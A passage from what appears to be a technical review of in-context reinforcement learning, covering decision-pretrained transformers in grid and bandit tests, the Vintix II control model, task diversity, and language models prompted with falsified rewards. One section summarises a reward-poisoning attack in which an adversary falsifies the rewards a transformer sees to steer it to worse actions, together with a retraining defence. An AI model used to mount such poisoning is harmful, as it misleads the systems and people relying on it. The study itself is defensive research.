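Theorem 1 makes no prediction once the context shows a reward on a held-out square, but we can still rule out that the model succeeded by choosing the best action for some distribution over the 80 training goals. In pretraining, the correct action on a held-out square was always to leave it, because the goal was always somewhere else, so staying is never the best action under any such distribution. A model that followed one would step off the goal and back on again, and would earn at most about half of the possible reward, or 46. The DPT earned much more than that, even from random contexts.

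So the model did something comparable to pulling arm 3 in the earlier three-armed bandit, but its pretraining was more helpful in the grid room. No pretraining example in the bandit had arm 3 as its label, whereas "stay" was the right answer on 80 other squares in the room. The network also receives positions as coordinates, so it could have learned to compare its own row and column with those of the rewarded square, move until they match, and then stay. Because this rule works for any goal in the room, a network that learned it would behave like a posterior sampler whose prior covers all 100 squares.

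Each neighbour of a held-out square had an 81% chance of being a training goal, and an interior held-out square had about a one in a thousand chance of having no trained neighbour. Every row and column almost certainly contained training goals too, so a held-out goal was a new combination of a familiar row and a familiar column. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) criticise Dark Room tests in general on these grounds. They imagine a chessboard with training goals only on the black squares. A goal on a white square is new, but an agent may reach it by interpolating between routes it has learned. The split of 80 training goals and 20 held-out goals is still a standard test of unseen tasks, and *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* used it again.

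Larger rooms make interpolation harder if the number of training goals stays the same. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) describes tests with 80 training goals and 20 test goals in rooms of three sizes:

| Room | Share of squares that are training goals | Chance that an interior test goal has no trained neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 20 × 20 | 20% | 41% |
| 40 × 20 | 10% | 66% |

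AD and DPT made little progress over 40 episodes, especially in the larger rooms. We would expect this if they depended on nearby training goals. But larger rooms also take longer to search, and both methods improved little even in the 10 × 10 room, where Lee and colleagues had found that DPT learned quickly. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the room size fixed and reducing the number of training goals.

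### Three tasks and four boxes

Two other navigation experiments by Lee and colleagues provide less evidence about new goals. In one, Dark Room had only three possible tasks. The pretraining data contained expert demonstrations of two, and the model then had to solve the third with demonstrations of those two as its context. It combined parts of the two routes into an optimal path to the goal, which researchers call stitching.

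The result is a drawing of a single path, with no success rate. It isn't clear how the model could tell where the third goal was. If the three tasks had different goals, the demonstrations would show rewards at squares that no longer gave them, and following those rewards would lead the model to the wrong square. If the tasks had the same goal but different starting points, the model only had to join a familiar route and follow it. Either way, the experiment tests whether the model can combine routes rather than whether it can respond to a new reward.

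The other experiment used Miniworld, a simulated 3D room with a differently coloured box in each corner. The agent sees small images and gets a reward only near the correct box. DPT solved the task from random and expert contexts, and learned faster online than AD and RL². But pretraining included all four possible tasks, one for each box, so the experiment shows that the method works with images but doesn't test it on new goals.

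A later Miniworld experiment shows that a DPT can fail even when every goal is familiar. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, restricted a DPT's query states to those that appeared in its pretraining contexts. The model performed poorly online, although the number of optimal labels was unchanged. A DPT that fails to reach a new goal may therefore have lacked labels for the states it entered along the way.

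### Learning from poorer demonstrations

Optimal labels are hard to obtain for most real problems, but Lee and colleagues found that labels from trained PPO agents worked nearly as well. Two later methods need neither optimal labels nor the learning histories that AD uses.

Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, made artificial learning histories. They took a policy with access to the goal, replaced nearly all of its actions with random ones, and then gradually reduced the share of random actions, so the result looks like an agent that is learning. As in AD, they trained a transformer to predict the next action. The environment was a 9 × 9 Dark Room with 65 training goals, 16 test goals and episodes of 20 steps.

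The transformer learned to reach unseen goals. In a harder version, the demonstrations always included some random actions, so the best policy in the data earned only 6.36 per episode, or 40% of the optimum. The transformer earned 14.08, close to 90% of the optimum. This is likely in part because random actions are spread over all five options. If half of a policy's actions are random, it still takes the correct action 60% of the time and each of the others only 10%, so a model that favours the most common action will filter out much of the noise. The model still has to work out where the goal is, and a comparison model that only imitated the demonstrations failed on unseen goals. The room had too few goals for a separate validation set, so Zisman and colleagues reported the last checkpoint instead of choosing the best one.

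Dong and colleagues used ordinary records of mediocre behaviour. Their Decision Importance Transformer (DIT) imitates the actions in these records but gives more weight to the good ones:

$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\hat{A}(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\log T_\theta(a \mid s, D)\right]$$

$T_\theta$ is the policy, $D$ is the context, and $\hat{A}(s,a)$ is the estimated advantage, which is how much more future reward action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the recorded policy would earn on average from that state. Separate transformers estimate the advantage from the recorded rewards. The experiments use $\eta = 1$, so an action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37. Rewards therefore affect the training loss directly, unlike in DPT.

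The trajectories in DIT's Dark Room data earned less than 30% of the optimal reward. On 20 unseen goals, DIT began below DPT and AD online but soon overtook both, and offline it was competitive with DPT. These results don't show that weighting by reward makes a model better at pursuing new goals, because the unseen goals were again located among trained ones and DPT may have been at a disadvantage. DIT and DPT used the same pretraining contexts, in which a policy that knew the goal chose some of the actions. Such contexts violate the compliance condition, and a DPT trained on them may treat the direction it has wandered in as a clue to where the goal is.

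### Goals near the edges

Moeini and colleagues designed a test that requires more than interpolation. In their SafeDarkRoom, the agent starts in the centre of a grid, for example 9 × 9 with 25 hidden obstacles, and receives a penalty of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. In pretraining, the probability that a square held the goal or an obstacle was proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$, where $d$ is the distance from the centre. At test it was proportional to $e^{\alpha d}$, so goals and obstacles were mostly near the edges.

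These test rooms were unlikely in pretraining but could still occur. If $\alpha$ were 1, for example, a corner would be about 290 times less likely than the centre to hold the goal in pretraining. The paper proves that the two distributions stop overlapping as $\alpha$ grows without limit, but at any finite value every square has some chance of holding the goal.

AD adapted to the edge rooms, with its return rising and its cost falling over successive episodes. It improved more slowly and less than SCARED, the researchers' own method, which trains on reward with a penalty for exceeding a cost limit. AD had done better than the reward-trained RL² in the bandit with odd and even arms, so SCARED's advantage here shows that training on reward doesn't always make a model worse at handling a reversed pattern. How often pretraining includes exceptions to the pattern may matter more.

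A version of noise distillation failed in the shifted tasks. Moeini and colleagues attribute this to a lack of varied behaviour in its training data. The demonstrator's knowledge of the goal may have contributed, because its noisy steps tend towards the goal from early in the history, and a model can follow that tendency instead of searching. An ordinary AD model trained on too little data behaved randomly, which suggests that it was incompetent rather than that it habitually searched the centre. The return and cost curves don't show which squares the other models' agents visited, so we can't use them to tell which of these two failures occurred. The researchers did not test a DPT.

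Two experiments with other transformers also went beyond interpolation between goals. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) reports tests on 50 maps of the grid game Frozen Lake, all larger than the training maps. The transformer had limited success at first but improved with experience. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, a transformer trained only on random nine-state decision processes had to cross a 3 × 3 grid with a cliff in the middle. It received random codes for states and actions instead of coordinates, so it couldn't interpolate between places on a map, but it still improved its policy from its context. However, this test is easier for it than for a DPT, because it imitates a learning algorithm that works on both grids and random processes.

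### Rearranged actions

Lee and colleagues also tested changes in the dynamics. In Dark Room (Permuted), the goal is always in the same corner, but the five actions are shuffled, so the action that moves the agent up in one task might move it left in another. The researchers tested the model on 20 of the 120 possible orders, all held out. Offline, given 100 sample steps as context, the model inferred the right policy every time and matched the optimal return of 83. (The goal is in the corner opposite the start, 18 steps away, and an agent that arrives on step 18 and stays there collects 83.) Online, its return jumped to nearly the optimum within one episode, once it had identified the new order.

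The model could do this without learning the full order of actions. To reach the far corner, it needs only the two actions that move towards it. If walls block movement, it can then stay on the goal by repeating those actions. Any given pair of actions serves as these two moves in six of the 120 orders. Pretraining almost certainly included at least one of those six, so the routes required by the held-out orders were not new.

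More importantly, the model could have succeeded while ignoring rewards completely. The goal never moves, and a step from one square to another shows what an action does whether or not it earns anything. The experiment therefore shows that the model can infer dynamics from its context, but not whether it seeks reward. A simple extension would be to shuffle the actions and also move the goal to a different corner. A model that had learned only to reach the old corner would work out the new actions, walk to that corner efficiently and stay there, earning nothing, much like the agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level.

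### When a change in dynamics tests adaptation

Even a large change in dynamics may not require a model to use its history. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grid world with a hidden wind. An agent against the downwind wall can't drift any further, so knowing the wind would barely help predict its next position. Away from the walls, if an agent has drifted east, the wind is probably blowing east, so the agent's position already reveals much of what its history would.

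They measure what remains to be learned as predictive headroom:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(T_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, \bar{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

$T_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the next state under the true hidden dynamics $\theta$. $\bar{T}$ gives the best prediction from the current state $s$ and action $a$ alone, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average evidence, in nats, that distinguishes the two. If headroom is near zero, a model with no memory can predict the next state almost as well as one given $\theta$.

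Smirnov and colleagues calculated headroom from 5,000 episodes of random actions in each setting. They compared it with two reference values that treat every version of the dynamics as equally plausible whatever the agent's position:

| Hidden factor | All squares | Squares visited | Headroom, using clues from position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Actions that sometimes fail | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |

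Headroom is similarly low for wind and failing actions, but for different reasons. Wind changes movement a great deal, but the agent's position reveals it. Failing actions leave few clues in the agent's position, but the versions of the dynamics differ little. When the researchers moved the agent to a random square and direction every two steps, the headroom for wind rose to 0.723 because the agent's position no longer recorded the drift.

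Dark Room (Permuted) scores high on this measure. If the agent acts at random, shuffling the actions doesn't change where it tends to end up, so its position gives no information about their order. In the middle of the room, an unfamiliar action could have any of five effects, so knowing the order provides $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 nats, of information. Near the walls some effects look the same, which lowers the room's average to about 1.5 nats. That is almost 20 times the headroom of the wind task, so success on this task is good evidence that the model used its context.

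But headroom measures only how useful the hidden dynamics are for prediction. Smirnov and colleagues kept rewards the same and trained no policies. Swapping the two actions that lead away from the goal would change many predictions but not the best route. A good test of adaptation needs high headroom and a best action that depends on the hidden dynamics, while a test of goal pursuit also needs the goal to change.

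### Negative and competing rewards

The costs in SafeDarkRoom are the closest thing in these experiments to negative rewards, but they arrive as a separate signal, and AD also received target values for reward and cost. AD's total return tended to fall when its cost target was raised, whereas SCARED used the extra allowance to get more reward. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding* adds a separate check that discourages actions with a high predicted cost, because a frozen policy may still choose actions that exceed the cost budget.

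Zisman and colleagues used Key-to-Door, a task in which an agent earns 1 for finding a hidden key and another 1 for opening a hidden door. Their model averaged 1.74, compared with 1.0 for the best policy in its training data. But the two rewards don't compete, since the agent needs the key to open the door.

The rewards in a DPT's context can also differ from the true rewards. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) studied an attacker who falsifies some of the rewards a DPT observes, to reduce the true reward it earns. Suppose two arms average 0.7 and 0.5, and the attacker adds 0.6 to half of the payouts from the worse arm. That arm now appears to average 0.8, and a DPT that treats the observed rewards as accurate will choose it. The researchers continued training the DPT on falsified contexts, with the truly best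 action as the label. In bandits, the retrained model did significantly better under attack than both standard algorithms and algorithms designed to resist corruption. Training on labels can therefore make a DPT rely less on the rewards in its context when they are a poor guide to the label.

These results don't show how an ordinary DPT would choose between two rewards of different sizes. In Dark Room, every pretraining reward was 0 or 1, and a 1 always marked the goal, so the network only had to learn that a nonzero reward shows where to go, not that more reward is better. An experimenter could test which it learned by giving it a context with a reward of 1 on one square and 5 on another, or with a single reward of −1. A model that had learned to seek higher rewards would choose the 5 and avoid the −1. A model that treated any nonzero reward as a marker might go to either square in the first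 context, and might go to the −1 square and stay there in the second.

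## Hundreds of control tasks and the effect of wider pretraining

In the grid rooms, a new task was usually another square to walk to. Polubarov and colleagues trained Vintix II, a single DPT, on 209 tasks, from walking robots to heating systems, and tested it on others. It usually matched its demonstrators when only the physics or surroundings were new, but rarely when the reward, object or body was new.

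The training tasks come from 10 domains and supply about 710 million transitions. The network has 928 million parameters and a context of about 4,000 transitions. Its training labels are the actions of a demonstrator for each task, usually a trained agent or a standard controller, so they are good but not always optimal. The researchers scale scores so that random actions get 0 and the demonstrator gets 1.

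### Sampling a continuous action

The earlier DPTs for bandits and grid rooms end in a softmax, which assigns a probability to each action on a fixed list. A robot's joints can take any value within a range, so there is no such list. The network could instead predict the centre and spread of a bell curve, but this works badly when two very different actions are both plausible. Suppose the best steering action is equally likely to be −1 or +1. The best-fitting bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so 38% of its samples fall within 0.5 of zero, far from either answer. Polubarov and colleagues suspect that this problem limited earlier DPTs with continuous actions.

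Their model uses flow matching, which learns to move random noise towards plausible actions. Each training example combines a label $a^*$ with a noise value $x_0$ from a normal distribution and a random time $t$ between 0 and 1. The network sees a point $x_t$ on the straight line from the noise to the label and predicts the velocity along that line:

$$\min_\eta \; \mathbb{E}\left\| v_\eta(h, x_t, t) - (a^* - x_0) \right\|^2, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,a^*$$

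Here $v_\eta$ is the predicted velocity and $h$ is the transformer's encoding of the context and query state. To choose an action, the model draws a new $x_0$ and follows the predicted velocities from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. In the steering example, a point at position 0.5 when $t = 0.5$ has an 88% chance of belonging to an example with the label +1, so the average velocity points towards +1. Starting values above zero end at +1 and those below zero end at −1, so the model chooses each action half the time. The loss is a squared error, like the one that could leave a pricing model stuck at 1.5, but it trains the model to predict the average velocity at each point along the way instead of the average final action.

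This is also why Polubarov and colleagues say that flow matching preserves posterior sampling. A flow that exactly fits the labels reproduces the variation among labels with the same context, as an exactly fitted softmax does, so each sampled action corresponds to one draw from the posterior.

The argument relies on the assumptions of Lee and colleagues' theorem. The training data violate one of them, the compliance condition, because the contexts come from noise distillation, in which a demonstrator that already knows the task chooses many of the actions. To check for posterior sampling, Polubarov and colleagues gave the model between 0 and 500 transitions from a demonstrator and sampled 100 actions for each query state. The actions became less varied as the context grew, which is consistent with posterior sampling. But a model that only copied the demonstrator would also become more certain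 with more examples.

### Held-out tasks by what changed

Polubarov and colleagues count 46 held-out tasks, apparently excluding the 11 robot tasks whose physics they altered. The network has a separate encoder and decoder for each format of observations and actions. In one of the 46 tasks, two robot hands pass an object. No training task had the same format, so the network couldn't attempt this one, and the researchers gave it a score of 0. The table sorts the other 56 tasks, including the 11 with altered physics, by their main change. In online tests, the model started with an empty context, and in offline tests it received 2,500 transitions from the demonstrator.

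| What changed | Held-out tasks | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity and viscosity | 11 robot tasks (MuJoCo) | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Setting of an industrial plant | 5 (Industrial-Benchmark) | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Physical system to control | 3 (ControlGym) | −4.5 to 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weather, month or road | 19 (SinerGym, CityLearn, MetaDrive) | −0.1 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.2 |
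| Body and scene | 6 two-dimensional puzzles (Kinetix) | 0.0 to 1.0 | −0.1 to 1.0 |
| Object or what to do with it, one arm | 5 (Meta-World) | 0.0 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| Object or what to do with it, two hands | 4 (Bi-DexHands) | −1.3 to 0.3 | −1.2 to 0.3 |
| Reward only | 3 humanoid tasks (HumEnv) | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.2 |

In the first four rows, the model scored at least 0.8 online on 33 of 38 tasks. In the last four rows, it did so on one of 18. Demonstrations raised these counts to 35 and four. The paper's domain averages are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, so they may not reflect failures such as the −4.5 in ControlGym.

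Many of the successes may have needed no adaptation. In the robot tasks with altered physics, the demonstrators often did worse than usual. For example, their average return fell from 1,000 to 222 for balancing a pole on a cart, and from about 6,400 to 5,000 for a four-legged robot. The demonstrators therefore seem to have been trained on ordinary physics. If so, a model could score about 1.0 by ignoring the change and doing what it did in training.

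The format of the context also suggests that the model made little use of information about dynamics. Polubarov and colleagues left out the state that followed each action, since including it did not affect performance, and they shuffled the transitions. The context therefore records the reward for each action, but not directly where the action led. Similarly, a model that has learned to drive can follow a new road by looking at it, without learning from its earlier rewards.

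### Tasks that require reading rewards

The humanoid tasks are the cleanest test of whether the model uses rewards. The body and the format of the observations stay the same, and only the reward function differs, so one task might reward crawling and another a headstand. The model did little better than random actions on the three held-out tasks, but this doesn't show that it ignored the rewards. It also scored 0.5 or less online on eight of the 12 humanoid tasks in its training set, so it may simply have been bad at controlling the humanoid. About eight episodes of demonstrations did not help with the new tasks either, although the right actions were there to copy. (A rotation task appears under the same name in both the training and test results, with online scores of 0.5 and 0.1, and the paper does not explain the overlap.)

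In Kinetix, the agent must bring a green shape into contact with a blue one while avoiding red ones. Polubarov and colleagues removed the colours from the observations so that here too the model would have to infer the reward from its context. On the training puzzles, however, it already nearly matched the demonstrators in the first episode, when its context held little experience. It had probably learned to recognise each puzzle from its layout.

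The model scored 0.4 or less online on five of the six new tasks, and 1.0 on the other, a difficult arm task. Judging by the names, training included three similar tasks, in which an arm moves left, right or up. But a similar training task was not always enough, since the model scored only 0.2 on a walking task even though training included an easier version of it.

Meta-World, which simulates a robot arm, provides better evidence that the model can sometimes adapt. Polubarov and colleagues tested the model on the five new manipulation tasks and on the 45 training tasks with new goal positions. On the training tasks with new goals, it averaged 85% of the demonstrators' performance online. It isn't clear whether the observations included the goal's position. If they did, the model could have reached new goals without using the rewards.

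On five of these 45 tasks, including pushing a coffee cup, the model scored about 0 online but about 1 with demonstrations. It could therefore make the right movements but did not discover them from its own rewards. Demonstrations made a similar difference on two of the entirely new tasks, raising the score from 0.1 to 1.0 for inserting a hand and from 0.2 to 0.9 for unlocking a door.

Demonstrations contain the right actions as well as their rewards, so the model may succeed by copying the actions. Polubarov and colleagues describe what the model does as in-context imitation, and they name limited exploration at test time as a weakness. Removing the rewards from the demonstrations would show whether the model needs them. If its scores stayed the same, the offline results would not be evidence that it responds to reward.

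### Comparison with scaled algorithm distillation

An earlier model, Vintix, used algorithm distillation (AD) on a smaller collection of tasks. Polubarov and colleagues compared it with Vintix II, giving both models demonstrations in the context. Vintix II's normalised return was 63% higher on the new Meta-World tasks, 17% higher on the two-handed tasks and 4% higher on the robots with altered physics, with half as many demonstration transitions (2,500 instead of 5,000). Its return on the new Meta-World tasks was also 8.2% higher than REGENT's, a model that retrieves relevant examples from its demonstrations.

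The comparison doesn't show that DPT's labels are better than AD's, because Vintix II also had 3.2 times as much training data. A fair comparison would train both kinds of model on the same tasks with networks of the same size. The comparison also relies on demonstrations, so it mainly tests imitation. AD's supposed advantage is that it learns to improve from its own mistakes, and only an online test would measure that.

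### Why a wider range of tasks might help

The experiments with Vintix II don't show how much the variety of tasks contributed, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model on fewer tasks. The total of 209 tasks may also overstate the useful variety. Learning to heat a building probably teaches a model little about controlling a humanoid, and only 12 of the training tasks involved humanoids.

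Raparthy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Solve New sequential decision-making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, studied variety more directly. They gave transformers a handful of expert demonstrations and tested them on unseen tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games, and Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. Naively applied transformers did not learn from so few examples, but transformers trained on sequences of several trajectories did. Generalization improved with more varied tasks, larger models and datasets, and more randomness in the environment. It also improved when training sequences often contained several trajectories from the same level, a property called "burstiness".

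These results concern learning from experts, which is easier than learning from reward alone. Moeini and colleagues note in their survey that new Procgen games have proved especially difficult without expert demonstrations at test time. *Meta-DT* (2024) describes a related transformer trained on 15, 30 or 45 tasks. Training on more tasks usually improved its performance on new ones, especially when a four-legged robot had to run in a new direction. However, the test context again contained a few example trajectories.

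More tasks could help in two ways. They could leave smaller gaps between the training tasks, so that a model that treats each new task as the closest familiar one makes smaller mistakes. Or they could cause the network to learn a different procedure that works between and beyond the training tasks.

Researchers have separated these possibilities in linear regression, where the network sees input-output pairs and predicts the output for a new input. Suppose the output is the input times a hidden slope, and every training task has a slope of 1 or 4. If the true slope at test is 2, a Bayesian learner that considers only the training slopes will settle on 1, which fits the data better than 4. Given an input of 3, it will predict 3, although the correct output is 6. A learner that treats every slope as possible will soon predict about 6.

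Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of pretraining tasks in problems of this kind. With few tasks, transformers behaved like the restricted Bayesian learner. Beyond a threshold they stopped doing so, and their predictions approached those of a learner that considers all possible weights. Smaller gaps between pretraining tasks are unlikely to explain this when there are many weights, because the gaps shrink slowly as tasks are added. With eight weights, for example, halving the typical distance to the nearest pretraining task requires about 256 times as many tasks.

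Later work supports this result. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a consistent shift from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks increased, across experimental settings that included regression and a task about drawing balls from urns.

The range of tasks can matter as well as their number. In the regression experiments of *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each task is a direction in space. The training tasks cover a cap around one pole of a sphere, and the test tasks lie near the opposite pole. Networks began to generalise to the test tasks once the cap extended about 120° from its pole, whatever the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, such a cap covers three quarters of the sphere.

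*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) explains theoretically how training can help with tasks that had zero probability during training. It models tasks as belonging to low-dimensional subspaces (for example, different planes within a larger space). The model first learns what the tasks have in common, then learns the differences much more quickly. The theory covers a simplified setting, but experiments with transformers similar to GPT-2 were consistent with it.

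### Looking for the threshold in decision tasks

There seems to be no published test of whether DPTs have a similar threshold. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' pools of environments, where the model's actions moved further from those of an ideal Bayesian algorithm as the pool grew. This could be the start of a shift to a more general procedure, or the larger pools may just have been harder for the network to fit. Testing the models on environments outside the pool would help to distinguish these explanations.

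Reaching a threshold number of pretraining tasks may not be enough for a DPT, because its labels are actions. If arm 3 is never the best in pretraining, the network will learn to avoid it whether it trains on two bandits or ten thousand. A fair test would therefore make every arm the best in some pretraining bandits and vary only the number of bandits. The experimenter could then test the model on new combinations of payouts and check whether its choices match those of a posterior sampler restricted to the pretraining bandits.

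### Adding disturbed tasks to pretraining

Pretraining tasks can also be varied to address a particular weakness. In *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues added disturbed versions of each task to a DPT's pretraining. In Dark Room, an adversary sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with another one, with a probability of at most 0.2 in training and between 0.3 and 0.6 in one of the tests. The researchers used the best actions in the disturbed room as labels, so they didn't have to calculate a policy for the worst possible adversary, which takes a lot of computation.

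On held-out goals, the modified model earned more reward than an ordinary DPT and the other methods, particularly with stronger disturbances and with adversaries that favoured different actions from those in training. In Meta-World, where the disturbances affected the observations instead, the ordinary DPT's performance dropped significantly, while the modified model's dropped less. A second version reduces the need for optimal labels by using actions from the model's own later, more successful episodes.

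Posterior sampling can explain much of the improvement in Dark Room. In an ordinary room, a move to the left never takes the agent up, so a context that contains such a step is impossible under the pretraining prior, and the posterior is undefined. Once pretraining includes disturbed rooms, the same step is unusual but possible. Even if the model underestimates how common disturbances are, it can still infer where the goal is, and the best action will usually be the same. The experiment therefore shows that extra variety makes a DPT more robust, but the network need not have learned a procedure that works outside its prior.

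### The nearest-task hypothesis

Moeini and colleagues suggest that early networks trained by reinforcement learning may have generalised poorly because each network searched for similar pretraining tasks and acted as if it were in one of them. They attribute the better generalisation of newer networks to more advanced learning algorithms in the forward pass, but regard the reason for the improvement as an open problem.

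Posterior sampling is a less rigid version of the same idea. Either version can still do well on a new task if the closest pretraining task has the same best action. This would explain why Vintix II performed so well with new weather, roads and gravity, but so badly with new rewards.

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) studies networks that learn to predict labels from examples. It similarly distinguishes "task identification", where extra examples help only on tasks very similar to the training tasks, from general-purpose learning, where they also help on very different ones. It reports transitions between the two, so the hypothesis could be true of a network after narrow training but no longer true if the same network were trained more widely. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also warns that what an agent learns from a narrow range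 of tasks helps little in learning entirely new behaviours.

In one two-handed task, Vintix II learned to close a door inward in training and matched the demonstrator. When it had to close a door outward, it scored −1.3, a return of about 345, compared with 930 for random actions. Demonstrations barely helped. The model may have kept making the inward movement, but Polubarov and colleagues report only the returns, and other vigorous but useless movements could also do worse than random ones.

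Evidence from inside a network is harder to interpret. In *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022), a transformer had to make a simulated robot run at different target speeds. The transformer's internal memories formed groups that roughly matched the tasks, and memories near a boundary between groups could have belonged to either of two tasks. The hypothesis predicts this, but a network with a general learning procedure would also need to represent different target speeds differently.

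Other results are difficult to reconcile with the strict form of the hypothesis. The DPT in Dark Room stayed on squares that had never been goals, which was not the right action in any pretraining task. Moeini and colleagues also mention an agent that trained on tasks with a four-legged robot and then solved a task of balancing a pole on a cart. It is hard to see which training task the agent could have been acting out. But the bandits with reversed odd and even arms are not good evidence against the hypothesis, because pretraining probably included some reversed bandits.

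Kinetix would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could take a puzzle from the training set and change which shape the agent should touch. Because the observations leave out the colours, the two versions would look identical and differ only in their rewards. A model that identifies tasks by their appearance would keep solving the old puzzle. One that identifies them by their rewards might switch to a different training puzzle, while one with a general learning procedure should gradually find the new target.

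## Language models given altered rewards in their prompt

A model that improves as its context grows may be learning from the rewards in the context or only from the actions. Researchers can test which by changing the rewards while keeping the actions the same. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran this test on general language models, which are pretrained to predict text rather than optimal actions. The models improved almost as much with false rewards as with true ones. A DPT might not behave the same way, because its training favors using rewards much more strongly.

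### The same attempts with different rewards

In the main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B attempted 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain short Python problems, and the reward is the share of tests that the program passes. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments, and the reward measures progress towards the goal. The model made 50 attempts at each coding task and 10 at each science task. Its prompt contained earlier attempts at the same task, each followed by its reward.

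The researchers compared true rewards with three alterations. They flipped the rewards, so that a program that passed 90% of its tests got a 0.1, replaced them with random ones, or left them out. The baseline was a model that saw no earlier attempts. With true rewards, the model clearly beat this baseline on all three benchmarks. With flipped rewards, its learning curve was still closer to the true-reward curve than to the baseline, although slightly below the true-reward curve on the coding tasks. The other two alterations had no statistically detectable effect on the final scores:

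| Benchmark | True minus random rewards (95% interval) | True minus no rewards (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (scored 0 to 1) | 0.005 (−0.064 to 0.075) | 0.037 (−0.056 to 0.130) |
| MBPP+ (scored 0 to 1) | 0.028 (−0.042 to 0.098) | 0.014 (−0.064 to 0.091) |
| ScienceWorld (range of about 80) | −0.76 (−9.40 to 7.86) | 1.96 (−6.73 to 10.64) |

The intervals are wide enough to allow a modest benefit from true rewards. A false reward can also complicate the comparison by changing the next attempt, which then becomes part of later prompts. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every version of the prompt contained the same five attempts. They tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on 30 problems from each coding benchmark.

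Of the 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over the baseline. In 133, true rewards beat the baseline but did no better than random or flipped ones. True rewards beat all the alternatives in only 14, which is fewer than expected even if rewards had no effect. In that case, if scores never tied, true rewards would score highest in at least a third of the 147 improved cases, or about 49. The most likely explanation is that many scores tied, perhaps because the model solved the problem whatever the rewards were, and we can't tell from such problems whether rewards matter.

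### Which attempts the model repeats

Kwon and colleagues also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated an earlier program. They put ten attempts in the prompt and calculated how much more probable one of them, $\tau^*$, became because it was there:

$$\Delta = \log \pi(\tau^* \mid q, \mathcal{M}) - \log \pi(\tau^* \mid q, \mathcal{M} \setminus \tau^*)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability, $q$ is the problem and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of attempts. The log-probabilities are averages per token (a word or part of a word). For the attempt with the lowest reward, $\Delta$ was 0.416 when the prompt contained no rewards, so each token became about 1.5 times as probable on average. Adding the true low reward reduced $\Delta$ to 0.360, and labelling the attempt as the best raised it to 0.474.

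The difference between the true and false rewards is 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt. The researchers describe the effect of reward as at most 14% of that effect, since 0.474 is 0.058 above 0.416, but their figure compares a false reward with no reward.

They then sampled programs from the model and counted exact repeats, ignoring differences in formatting:

| Prompt | Repeats of the worst attempt | Repeats of the best attempt |
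|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, with this attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

For the best attempt, adding the true rewards had a larger effect (1.2 points) than showing the attempts (0.7 points). These small differences are not very reliable, though, because the paper's appendix gives 2.4% instead of 1.6% for the best attempt with a flipped reward.

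Position had a much larger effect, but only on the best attempt. When that attempt came last, the model may have put more weight on its high reward, or it may have been more likely to copy a program it could recognize as good without the reward. Reordering the attempts in a prompt without rewards would help distinguish these explanations.

Discouraging the model from repeating the attempts in its prompt had little effect. When the prompt showed ten attempts with their true rewards, 30.5% of the model's programs matched one of them, compared with 16.3% when the prompt contained only the problem. Labelling every attempt a failure lowered the rate to about 27%, and telling the model to try something different left it at about 30%.

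### Why false rewards did so little harm

Kwon and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may be unable to read the rewards, or it may read them and still imitate the attempts it prefers. They say their experiments don't distinguish between the two, but some of their results are evidence against the first. The shifts in repetition matched the direction expected from the rewards. And when they replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words from "failure" to "success", flipping the rewards did reduce performance, so the model could use the information at least when it came in words.

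*Semantic Bandits* (2026) gives some support to the second reading. Language models chose between arms with meaningful names, and misleading names severely reduced their performance. The models did respond to reward values, but partly through expectations about scale. They explored much more when rewards were negative than when rewards were positive, even though the two versions of the problem were formally equivalent.

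The rewards may also have been redundant. A coding problem describes what the program should do, so a capable model can evaluate an earlier attempt without them. Suppose that after reading two programs, it assigns odds of 20 to 1 that the first is better. If it also assigns an 80% probability to the rewards ranking the programs correctly, flipped rewards lower those odds only to 5 to 1. The model would justifiably still choose the first program.

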